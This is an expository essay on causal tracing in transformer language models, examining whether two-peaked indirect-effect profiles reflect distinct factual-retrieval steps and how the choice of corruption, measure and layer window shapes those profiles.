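# Whether causal-tracing profiles reveal distinct retrieval steps in factual recall

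## Factual recall in a transformer and what would count as a retrieval step

Factual recall occurs when a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", using only information stored in its weights during training. Causal tracing tests which parts of the network contribute to this. It corrupts the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores internal states one at a time from an uncorrupted run to see which of them bring "Seattle" back. The indirect effect of a state is the degree to which restoring it recovers the answer. A profile is a plot of the indirect effect against the layers of the network, for one position in the text and one kind of module.

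Some causal-tracing profiles have two peaks, meaning two ranges of layers where the effect is higher than in the layers around them. Whether these peaks reflect two steps in retrieving the fact depends partly on how the network works and partly on what "retrieve" means.

### The prompt and the network

The prompt above shortens one from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced causal tracing of facts. In the paper, a fact is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Here the subject is "The Space Needle", the relation is "is in the city of", and the object is "Seattle". The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. The same subject can go with other relations ("The Space Needle opened in the year"), and the same relation can be worded differently.

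Before the network runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them. Names often break into several pieces: Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues did their main tracing, has 48 layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position:

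h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is the output of the layer's attention module, and m is the output of its MLP, the feed-forward part. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless a later addition cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model produces 480 vectors h(i, l), and a profile follows a single position through the 48 layers.

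Attention is the only module that carries information from one position to another. Each attention module consists of several heads. In the description that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give of a head, one pair of weight matrices determines where the head attends and another pair determines what it transmits. The MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time. It computes

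m = W_out σ(W_in x)

where x is the vector at that position after attention has made its addition, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function. Many researchers treat this as a key-value memory. W_in holds patterns, or keys. When x matches a key, the module adds the corresponding value from W_out to the residual stream. On this view an MLP could respond to a vector that stands for the Space Needle by adding a vector that stands for Seattle, which is why the search for stored facts has concentrated on MLPs.

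### What the subject position can draw on

GPT-2 and most other well-known language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens to its left. A causal mask enforces this by setting each position's attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, so the corresponding weights are zero after normalisation.

Because of the causal mask, the vector at "Needle" is the same at every layer whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or "opened in the year". A lookup at that position can therefore only bring in properties of the Space Needle in general. The choice between the city and the year has to happen at a later position, which can attend to both the subject and the relation. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel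 is", in which the relation comes before the name. The position of "Merkel" can then attend to "mother tongue", so a peak there may reflect a much more specific computation. Readers should therefore check the prompt template before interpreting a subject profile from an autoregressive model.

A masked diffusion language model has no causal mask. Training replaces each token of a text with a mask token with a randomly chosen probability, and the model learns to recover all the masked tokens at once from the visible tokens on both sides (Park and Jo, 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*). To generate text, the model starts from a fully masked answer, predicts every masked position, fills in its most confident predictions, and repeats. The readout position, where the model predicts the answer, is therefore the masked answer slot instead of the last token of the prompt.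 Two such models recur in research on factual recall. LLaDA was trained from scratch, and Dream was initialized from the weights of the autoregressive model Qwen2.5.

In such a model, "Needle" can attend to "city" from the first layer on. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, report that this happens in LLaDA-8B. When they let the subject tokens in the first attention layer attend only to the relation tokens, 84% of that layer's causal effect on the answer remained, compared with 3% when each subject token could attend only to itself. So an early lookup at the subject position in LLaDA may already be a lookup of the city, which the causal mask rules out for the same sentence in GPT-2. Unlike GPT-2, a diffusion model can also take a sentence with the subject masked and the object visible, and Guo and colleagues found that the object position then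 plays the subject position's usual role.

### Three claims behind a two-peaked profile

Suppose that the profile at some position has a peak in the early layers and another in the late ones. Someone may offer it in support of any of three claims:

- **The location claim:** both ranges of layers matter. Restoring clean states in either of them brings back some of the answer.
- **The stage claim:** different work goes on in the two ranges, for example a lookup in the early layers and transport of the result in the late ones.
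- **The two-lookup claim:** in both ranges the model draws on its weights for information about the answer.

The location claim does little more than describe the measurement. It can be true even if one of the layer ranges computes nothing of interest, because a state at layer 20 may matter only for the information that layer 5 wrote into it. The stage claim requires evidence about what each range does, which a curve of recovered probability doesn't provide. The two-lookup claim requires even more evidence, because transport must be ruled out as the explanation for either peak.

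Most published interpretations claim distinct stages but not distinct retrieval steps. Meng and colleagues found two regions of high effect in GPT-2 XL, one at the last subject token and one at the end of the prompt. On the paper's project page, they place retrieval at the early region and say that attention at the late one brings the information to the end of the computation, which amounts to one lookup and one transfer. The two regions are at different token positions, so they are peaks in two separate profiles. Guo and colleagues report a case more relevant to the question here, because both peaks are in a single profile. In LLaDA-8B, the profile over the subject tokens rises at layers 0 to 8 and again at layers 18 to 25. They too conclude that only the early peak is a site of retrieval, and they describe the later one as a conduit.

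A model could use two lookups to recall a fact, either in sequence or in parallel. To complete "The mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands is", it might first retrieve Seattle and then use Seattle to retrieve the mayor. In the parallel case, each lookup would add part of the support for the same answer.

### What a retrieval step adds

A retrieval step is a computation that uses the model's weights to add information about the answer that was not yet in the residual stream, taken across all positions together. If attention copies "Seattle" from the subject position to the last token, that is not a retrieval step, because the residual stream already contained the information at the subject position.

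The phrase "did not yet hold" needs a definition because, in a strict sense, the words "Space Needle" and the network's weights already determine the answer before the first layer runs. The layers change how much further computation is needed to extract it. Here, a state holds the answer once a simple decoder that contains no information about where landmarks are could extract it from that state.

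In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used a test of roughly this kind on a dataset of 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays one of three sports. They trained logistic regression classifiers to predict the sport from the model's activations at different layers, and took the layers where accuracy rose rapidly to be those that look up the fact. The test suits a question with three possible answers, but the facts in CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset, are too varied to fit a small set of categories, so Guo, Syed and colleagues had to use a different method there. Even for the athletes, accuracy could rise at a layer that only rearranges information into a form a linear classifier can use.

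The same ambiguity affects the word "retrieval" in general. Hochman and colleagues say the term is not well defined, since it may mean a gradual accumulation over many layers or the point at which the representation becomes rich enough to yield the answer. They list three things a necessary layer may do. It may extract all or part of the answer from the parameters, transform the subject's representation so that extraction becomes possible, or put extracted values into a form from which the answer can emerge. Only extraction meets the definition given here, so a layer can be necessary for recall without being a retrieval step.

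A retrieval step can also span several layers. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the outputs of several middle MLPs accumulate before attention copies the sum. Counting five neighbouring layers that each add a little information as five lookups would be odd, so a run of such layers within one peak counts as one step below. Two separate peaks are two retrieval steps if the layers in each peak add information about the answer that was missing before them.

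"Stage" is a broader term that covers any separable part of the computation. The Space Needle prompt requires at least four stages besides lookup.

Neither "Space" nor "Needle" alone identifies the tower, so the model has to combine the subject's tokens. Early attention layers gather the name at its last token. Restoring a state there can recover the answer by restoring the name, even though the network has not yet produced anything about Seattle at that point.

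A retrieval step also has to select the relation, so that the model outputs the city rather than the year of opening. The relation can raise the probability of city names in general, but it would do the same if the subject were the Eiffel Tower, so this effect does not count as retrieving this fact. In practice, the contributions of the subject and the relation mix. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) breaks down each attention head's contribution to the score of each vocabulary token by the tokens the head reads from. For some heads, the subject tokens and the relation tokens each give the correct answer a high score, but not the highest. Blocking attention from earlier relation tokens to the subject also showed that some information about the subject had already spread to the relation positions, so a state's position is an unreliable guide to its content.

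The model must also move information to the readout position and then perform the readout, in which the last layers turn a vector into a high probability for the token "Seattle". The type of module involved may not distinguish these steps from lookup, with MLPs doing the lookup and attention moving the information, because Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract the answer often have mappings from subjects to attributes in their own parameters. Such a head may add the answer while moving other information, and would then perform both retrieval and transfer.

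### Why the difference matters

Meng and colleagues want to locate facts both to understand large networks and to repair their mistakes. For repair, what an edit has to change depends on the number and kind of stages. If the model looks the city up once and then transports it, editing the lookup changes everything downstream, while editing the transport leaves "Seattle" in place for prompts that reach it by another route. If the model looks the city up twice, editing one lookup leaves the other still adding the old answer.

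The results of editing experiments fit this concern. In GPT-2 XL, according to the project page, edits to attention in the late region worked fairly well on the edited prompt but did not carry over at all to other wordings. Guo, Syed and colleagues compared edits in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Edits confined to the lookup layers held up better under multiple-choice questions, and under attempts to retrain the old fact, than edits in places chosen by causal tracing and similar methods. They hypothesize that methods which score a component only by its effect on the output tend to select the components that extract and format answers, and so leave the stored information in the model. If so, developers who use these methods to remove dangerous or private knowledge would suppress only one way of asking for it.

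*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit at a traced location does not by itself show that the edit had to be made there, or that the location was the best one. Park and Jo found that the best layers to edit in their diffusion models overlapped with the traced site but did not match it exactly, and they chose their layers by measuring the edits directly.

The distinction also matters for explaining errors. Suppose a model says the Space Needle is in Portland. If the error arose at the lookup, it should recur when someone asks which airport is nearest to the tower. If the lookup was correct and the relation or readout step failed, the model may still answer other questions about the tower's location correctly. An investigator who reads a two-peaked profile as two lookups would search for two stored copies of the fact, when there may be one copy and a fault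 in a later step.

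## Running a causal trace

Meng and colleagues illustrate causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". The tokenizer splits the prompt into seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". The last subject token is "le". The model has 48 layers, so it computes 336 hidden states h(i, l) for this prompt, and a full trace tests each one.

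### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt. The experimenter stores all 336 hidden states and notes the probability of "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer:

h′(i, 0) = h(i, 0) + ε, for each subject token i

The prime marks a state from the corrupted run, and ε is Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation that Meng and colleagues measured for token embeddings over a body of text. The noise is added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" but not to those of "is in downtown". The model then runs as usual, but every state that depends on the subject now differs from its value in the clean run.

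In Stanford NLP's *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a replication with code, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" for this prompt to about 2.6%, almost level with "Toronto" (2.6%), "Chicago" (2.5%) and "Houston" (2.4%). The words "is in downtown" still suggest a large North American city, but nothing identifies which one.

The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings as the corrupted run. At one token i and one layer l, the experimenter overwrites the corrupted state h′(i, l) with the stored clean state h(i, l). The remaining layers then run without further intervention. All the other subject states at layer l are still corrupted, so if the probability of "Seattle" rises, the restored vector must contain information that the noise had destroyed and later layers can use.

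Each such run yields one number for one state. A full trace of the Space Needle prompt takes 336 runs. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten noise samples for each text, which brings the total for this prompt to 3,360 runs.

A causal trace can also corrupt the subject by swapping in another name instead of adding noise. An earlier version of the paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), opens with a swap between the soccer player Megan Rapinoe and the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Copying a single hidden state from a sentence about Rapinoe into one about O'Neal could change the predicted sport from basketball to soccer.

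### Total effect and indirect effect

Write P_clean, P_corrupted and P_restored(i, l) for the probability of the correct answer in the three runs. The total effect is the probability that the corruption removed:

TE = P_clean − P_corrupted

The indirect effect of a state is the probability that came back when the experimenter restored it:

IE(i, l) = P_restored(i, l) − P_corrupted

Dividing the second by the first gives the normalised indirect effect, which is the share of the loss that the state recovers:

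IE(i, l) / TE = (P_restored(i, l) − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that restoring the state had no effect on the answer's probability, and a value of 1 means that it restored the full clean probability. The value is negative if placing a clean vector among corrupted ones makes the answer less likely.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.55. All probabilities in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

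| State restored | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Space", layer 15 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| "le", layer 15 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| "downtown", layer 40 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The last two shares add up to 1.40, which is possible because indirect effects can overlap. In the clean run, much of the information at "downtown" in layer 40 may have come from "le" in layer 15. Restoring either state would then repair the same route. Two high values in a profile therefore don't imply two independent contributions.

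Meng and colleagues average over many facts to describe a model instead of a single sentence. The average total effect (ATE) is the mean of TE, and the average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of IE for states at the same layer and in the same role, such as the last subject token. They group states by role instead of exact position because prompts differ in length.

An average effect can be normalised in two ways, which can produce different curves. Suppose a second invented fact has a clean probability of 0.10, a corrupted probability of 0.06, and a probability of 0.10 after the last subject token is restored at layer 15, so its normalised effect is 1.00. The mean of the two facts' normalised effects is 0.80, but dividing the average indirect effect (0.185) by the average total effect (0.295) gives 0.63. Averaging the normalised effects gives both facts equal weight, although the corruption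 hardly changed the second fact's probability. The ratio for a single fact can also become enormous when its total effect is close to zero. Readers need to know which calculation produced a normalised profile.

These quantities come from causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Jesse Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020 to search for the neurons and attention heads behind gender bias, and Meng and colleagues credit them with showing that the method suits this kind of problem. In a causal trace, the subject is the cause, the probability of the answer is the outcome, and the hidden state is the mediator. The indirect effect is the change in that probability when the subject stays corrupted but the hidden state is set to the value it would have had with the subject intact.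 Mediation analysis also defines a direct effect, which passes through everything except the mediator. Meng and colleagues computed it and found it noisy and uninformative.

Corrupting first and repairing afterwards has a practical advantage over only erasing information, which can measure how much losing a state hurts the answer. Meng and colleagues present their paired interventions as a way to also measure how much a state contributes when it is present.

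### Whole states and single modules

Because a hidden state is a running sum, restoring h(i, 15) also restores everything the modules at that position have contributed up to layer 15. A high indirect effect there does not show which layer made the vector useful.

Restoring the output of one module is a narrower intervention. For the MLP in layer l, the state becomes

h′(i, l−1) + a′(i, l) + m(i, l)

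where only the last term is clean. The sum from earlier layers and the attention output are still corrupted. The clean MLP output is what this module added when it could read an intact subject, so the intervention tests that one addition. An experimenter can do the same with the attention output.

Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output had "generally negligible effects", which they took as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers at once, from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. The choice of ten layers affects the curve, so the window width needs its own check.

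Some features of a windowed profile come from the windowing itself. Neighbouring points share nine of their ten layers, so the curve will look smooth even if the contributions of single layers are jagged. A peak at layer 17 represents layers 13 to 22 together. The window is cut short at the edges, covering only six layers for the point plotted at layer 0 and five for the point at layer 47, so low values there may partly reflect a smaller intervention. Implementations can differ slightly in how they place the window. Stanford NLP's code begins it five layers below the plotted layer instead of four, which can move a whole curve by one layer. Meng and colleagues number layers from 0, so a reader who compares their results with a paper that counts from 1 has to allow for another one-layer shift.

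### What the trace found in GPT-2 XL

For the main experiment, Meng and colleagues wanted facts that GPT-2 XL could state. They had the model continue prompts from their CounterFact dataset, always taking the most probable next token, and kept the texts in which the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word. They then drew 1,000 of these texts at random. The prompt for each trace was all the text before the object, including any words the model had generated.

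In this sample, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues report an average total effect (ATE) of 18.6%. This figure and the indirect effects below are differences between probabilities, measured in percentage points. An AIE of 8.7% means that restoring a state raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.7 percentage points, not that it recovered 8.7% of the loss. The last column here converts the indirect effects into shares of the ATE, which the paper does not do.

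| What was restored | Token | Layer at the peak | AIE, in points | Share of ATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | Window around 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | Not reported | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token | Window around 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

The last AIE, 8.0 points, is the average probability after this restoration (16.5% in the supplement) minus the average probability in the corrupted run.

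The published figures for restoring a single state at layer 15 are inconsistent. The AIE of 8.7 points implies that restoring the state raised the answer's probability to about 17.2%, but the supplement gives 15.0%, which would be an effect of only 6.5 points. The supplement also gives 15.0% for the MLP window, where it agrees with the AIE of 6.6 points, so the single-state figure may be a mistake. The effect at the early site is large either way, but the discrepancy matters when comparing the heights of the state and MLP curves.

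The supplement also gives results for the best location in each text, rather than the best on average. Restoring the most effective single state at the last subject token raised the probability of the answer to 19.5% on average. The corresponding figure for a window of MLP outputs was 23.6%, close to the clean 27.0%, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed location. For attention it was 19.4%, compared with 16.5%. Some gap is inevitable, because choosing the maximum for each text favors lucky draws of noise. But the gap is about 9 points for MLPs and 3 for attention, which suggests that the best MLP window varies more from fact to fact than the best attention window. Averaging blurs this variation, so the peak of an average profile may be lower and broader than the peaks for individual facts.

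Across the 1,000 facts, 95% confidence intervals separated both sites from the layers around them, so the two sites are unlikely to be sampling noise. This supports the location claim for the average over these facts in GPT-2 XL.

### Why only the early site was a discovery

Meng and colleagues called the strong states at the late site "unsurprising" and those at the early site "a new discovery". The difference follows from the network's architecture.

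The model computes its prediction from the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token, so restoring that state brings back the full clean probability for any fact, whatever the earlier layers did. Restoring the state at the same position before the first layer changes nothing, because no noise was added to "downtown", the last prompt token. The curve for this token must therefore rise from zero to the total effect, so only the layers in which it rises and the shape of the rise are findings.

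The strong effect of attention at this position is partly due to the model's architecture. Only attention moves information between positions, so some attention modules there must bring in information about the subject for the model to answer. They might deliver "Seattle", already retrieved at the subject's position, or a description of the Space Needle that later MLPs map to the city. Restoring clean attention outputs would recover the answer in either case.

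Some effect was also bound to appear at the subject, since the noise was added there and the information has to leave by some route. The curve must end at zero because no module reads the state at "le" after the last layer, so restoring it there has no effect. If the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding undoes the entire corruption, and the curve begins at 100%. If the name has several tokens, restoring one embedding leaves the others noisy, and the curve can begin low and rise as later layers combine the tokens.

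The architecture did not determine the other results. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, 15 layers into the network, brought back nearly half of what the noise had removed. GPT-2 XL could instead have passed the name on to the end of the prompt in its first few layers, in which case the subject profile would have dropped to zero almost at once, or it could have spread the useful information evenly over the tokens of the name. The architecture also did not guarantee that MLPs would account for a large share of the effect at that position, because attention could have produced most of it by gathering the tokens of the name.

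### From two sites to retrieval and transport

Meng and colleagues hypothesize that these results reflect one lookup and one transfer. Each middle-layer MLP "produces outputs that recall memorized properties about that subject", and then "the summed information is copied to the last token by attention at high layers". Their hypothesis places the stored fact in the middle-layer MLPs, at the last token of the subject.

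The traces alone don't establish this mechanism. The late attention window had a slightly larger average effect than the early MLP window (8.0 points against 6.6), so the effect sizes give no reason to think that the MLPs retrieve the fact and attention carries it. Meng and colleagues based that interpretation on the key-value view of MLPs and on a study that had observed attention copying information between positions. They also ran a variant of the trace in which the MLPs at the subject could not respond to the restored state, and the early-layer states then lost their effect. This is better evidence that recall requires the middle MLPs to process the subject's vector, but it doesn't settle whether they add the answer or prepare the vector for a lookup elsewhere.

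Meng and colleagues worded their hypothesis more cautiously in the published version of the paper than in the earlier one. In the earlier version, they hypothesised that the mapping computed by the middle MLPs "is factual knowledge retrieval", and they assigned "knowing" to the early site and "saying" to the late one. On this reading, the early site retrieved abstract knowledge about the subject, and the late site chose the concrete word. In the published version, they hypothesised that the mapping "recalls facts about the subject". They still distinguish knowing from saying on their project page, mainly on the basis of editing experiments.

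Another part of the hypothesis affects how to interpret profiles with two peaks at the same token. Earlier work had found that exchanging layers of a transformer barely changes its behaviour. From this, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, and that the order of these layers has no special importance. If that is right, a single fact might be stored in two separate layers, but an average over many facts should show one broad peak. Their hypothesis would not explain two clear peaks in the averaged subject profile, with a dip between them, because it includes only one role for the middle layers.

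## Choosing the corruption, the measure and the layer window

A clear dip between two peaks would count against the single role that Meng and colleagues gave the middle layers, if the dip comes from the model rather than from the settings of the trace. Meng and colleagues corrupted the input with Gaussian noise, measured differences in probability and used ten-layer windows. Researchers who changed one of these settings have obtained different peaks, sometimes from the same model.

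### The corruption

An experimenter can add noise to the subject, swap in another subject, or mask the subject by replacing it with something that is the same for every prompt, such as a mask token or a constant vector.

Adding noise and swapping the subject remove different information. If the Eiffel Tower replaces the Space Needle, the prompt still names a famous tower, so restoring a state can only bring back what distinguishes the two. Heavy noise may also destroy the information that the subject is a tower, or even a place. Restoring a state that holds only "this is a landmark" could therefore raise the probability of "Seattle" after noise but barely change it after a swap.

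*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared noise with prompt swaps on factual recall. The paper used 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the replacement. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers a fairly high average probability, 49.0%. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time.

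The profile had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, close to the one Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under swaps, and the gap was similar in GPT-2 large.

The effects over the first three layers were also large, but Zhang and Nanda disregarded them because the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. A five-layer window centred on layer 0, 1 or 2 includes that MLP, which would explain why the large effects span three layers. A reader unaware of this would count two peaks in the subject profile, one of them due to this MLP.

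Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms because it produces embeddings that did not occur in training. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name to the end of the prompt. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Adding noise to the second "John" reduced this to 0.26, close to the 0.21 for "John". Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention recovered the full clean score after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only 0.49 after noise. Noise can therefore hide a component's contribution by disrupting the components that use its output.

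The bias can reverse. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers produced effects up to four times as concentrated as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where a suitable replacement exists, but they don't dismiss the peaks found with noise. The peak may be weaker under swaps partly because the original subject and its replacement share information.

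A constant vector avoids the need to choose a particular replacement, but it can also confuse the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deleting information about the subject, which a corruption does, and inserting false or incoherent information, which it may also do and which they call spoofing. To limit spoofing, they train the constant for each component they restore, so that the model recovers as much of the answer's probability as possible from that component.

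They trained the constant on 60% of their prompts and tested GPT-2 XL on the rest. The correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% after noise and 8.7% with the constant. Noise leaves traces of the real embeddings, whereas the constant contains nothing about the individual subject. The table gives each effect as a share of the probability that the corruption removed.

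| Restored outputs | Noise | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Five attention layers at the last prompt token, best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| The same, average of windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Five MLP layers at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| Five MLP layers at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

The late attention site became higher and narrower, which supports the original finding. The early site stood out less. With noise, restoring the last subject token alone produced 57% of the effect of restoring all the subject tokens, but with the constant it produced only 32%. Li and Janson take this as evidence that earlier subject tokens matter more than Meng and colleagues thought.

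For attention at the subject tokens, the number of peaks depends on the corruption. Using nine-layer windows, Li and Janson found slightly positive effects from layer 0 to layer 30 with noise, but strong effects at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30 with the constant. Noise may have blurred two real regions in GPT-2 XL. Training the constant may also have exaggerated them, since it adapts the corruption to each window and so gives each window its best chance of showing an effect. Neighbouring points in such a profile don't share one corrupted run, even when the constants are tested on unseen prompts. A swap at the same positions would be a useful third measurement.

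In masked diffusion models, the mask token is a more natural constant to replace the subject with, because the models saw it throughout training. But masking the subject means the model has to predict a subject as well as an answer. Park and Jo used only Gaussian noise on the subject and left the masked answer slot unchanged. They found weaker, more diffuse effects in the diffusion models than in autoregressive ones and concluded that recall is spread over more layers and positions. The two kinds of model may also react differently to noise, so the conclusion would be safer if repeating the trace with masked or swapped subjects gave the same result.

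In some models, noise removes every peak from the causal-tracing profile. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) traced LLaVA, which answers questions about images and represents each image as 576 tokens. To corrupt the subject of "Which city is this building located in?", they had to add noise to the image tokens as well as to the words "this building". Restoring MLP or attention outputs then recovered no causal states, even with ten-layer windows. They attribute this to the large amount of noise.

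Their variant leaves the image intact and replaces "this building" with a phrase such as "Taj Mahal", so that the question no longer depends on the image. They found strong effects in MLP layers 1 to 4 when restoring only one layer at a time. In the text-only model LLaMA, they found the effects at layers 4 to 7 and needed windows of at least five layers.

Basu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts earlier and use less of their stored knowledge to do so. However, the words replaced in LLaMA's prompts name the subject, while those replaced in LLaVA's only refer to the image, which is still present in the corrupted run. Restoring an early layer may only restore the reference to the image, leaving later layers to identify the building and its city. The early peak shows that these early layers matter for the prompt, but it is weak evidence that they store the fact.

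### The measure

Probability is the most common measure and the easiest to understand, but it distorts the relative heights of peaks. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the logit of "Seattle" rises by 1 and all others stay the same, its odds grow by a factor of about 2.7. This raises a probability of 2% to 5.3%, but a probability of 27% to 50%.

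Suppose that restoring three layers separately raises the logit by 1, 2 and 4, starting from a corrupted probability of 2%. The probability then rises by 3.3, 11.1 and 50.7 percentage points. The largest effect is four times the smallest in logits but more than 15 times the smallest in probability. A modest second peak can therefore be hard to see next to a large one when a paper plots probabilities.

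The usual alternative is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen incorrect answer. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token in GPT-2 XL and compared the total effect at the last subject token with the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

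With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the measure, the last subject token had the smaller total. Its prominence in the original traces depends partly on the measure. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency in GPT-J.

Measuring probability also hides components that work against the correct answer, because once the corruption has made that answer unlikely, its probability can't fall much further. In the task with John and Mary, swaps left the correct name with a probability of 0.03. One head known to oppose the correct name had an effect of −0.022, which was too small to stand out from the other heads, although it did stand out in the logit difference. When a stronger corruption left the correct name at 0.0005, neither of the two known opposing heads could be detected from probability. A profile measured in probability could therefore show almost no effect at a layer that suppresses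 the answer.

The weakness of the logit difference is that it depends on the choice of rival answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the answer and "Milan" as the rival. Any hidden state that points to the United States would raise this difference, even if it favoured Ohio as much as Virginia. If the rival were "Ohio", a hidden state that favoured both equally would not change the difference.

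The logit difference may also rise without changing the model's prediction. Lu and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, they restored the contribution of one expert at the last prompt token. The logit difference rose by 0.463 on average, of which 0.394 came from a higher score for the answer and 0.069 from a lower score for the rival. The answer's probability and rank improved in about two-thirds of the 128 test facts, but the answer never became the model's top prediction.

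Some researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the clean run's. This doesn't require a rival answer, but restoring a state can improve the score by repairing the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the fact.

Normalising does not solve these problems, because dividing a single fact's profile by its total effect changes the profile's height but not its shape. Averaging normalised profiles can change the shape, since facts with a total effect near zero may dominate the mean. Recent papers guard against this in different ways. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* divides one average by another and ignores any amount by which a restoration raises an answer above its clean probability. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how models use the claims in a source, clips values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Lu and colleagues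 exclude facts whose logit difference drops by less than 0.5 under noise. This and their other filters left 256 of the 390 facts they examined for Qwen3, so their profile describes facts on which the corruption works well.

Zhang and Nanda also examined a measure from earlier research on arithmetic, which divides the gain by the answer's corrupted probability. If that probability is 0.001, a gain of one percentage point counts as 10. With swapped numbers, the measure produced a very pronounced peak in GPT-J, and they attributed much of its height to the tiny denominator.

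### The layer window

A window of several layers changes a profile even if the effects of single layers add up. The table shows four invented cases, with effects as shares of the total effect. Layers not mentioned have no effect. The ten-layer window runs from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it, as in Meng and colleagues' traces of GPT-2 XL. The five-layer window is centred on the plotted layer.

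| Effects of single layers | Profile with a ten-layer window | Profile with a five-layer window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 at layer 20 | 0.20 at layers 15–24 | 0.20 at layers 18–22 |
| 0.20 at layers 14 and 20 | 0.40 at layers 15–18, with 0.20 at 9–14 and 19–24 | 0.20 at layers 12–16 and 18–22, with 0 at 17 |
| 0.03 at each of layers 10–19 | Rises to 0.30 at layer 14, then falls | Rises to 0.15 at layers 12–17, then falls |
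| 0.03 at each of layers 5–35, except −0.10 at layer 20 | 0.30 at layers 9–14 and 25–30, with 0.17 between | 0.15 at layers 7–17 and 23–33, with 0.02 between |

In the first case, one strong layer becomes a plateau ten layers wide. In the second, two strong layers six apart merge into a single peak at layers 15 to 18, none of which has any effect alone. The five-layer window separates the two strong layers. Two isolated strong layers leave a dip between them only if they are further apart than the window is wide. With a ten-layer window, they must be at least 11 layers apart, about a third of the depth of a 32-layer model such as Mixtral.

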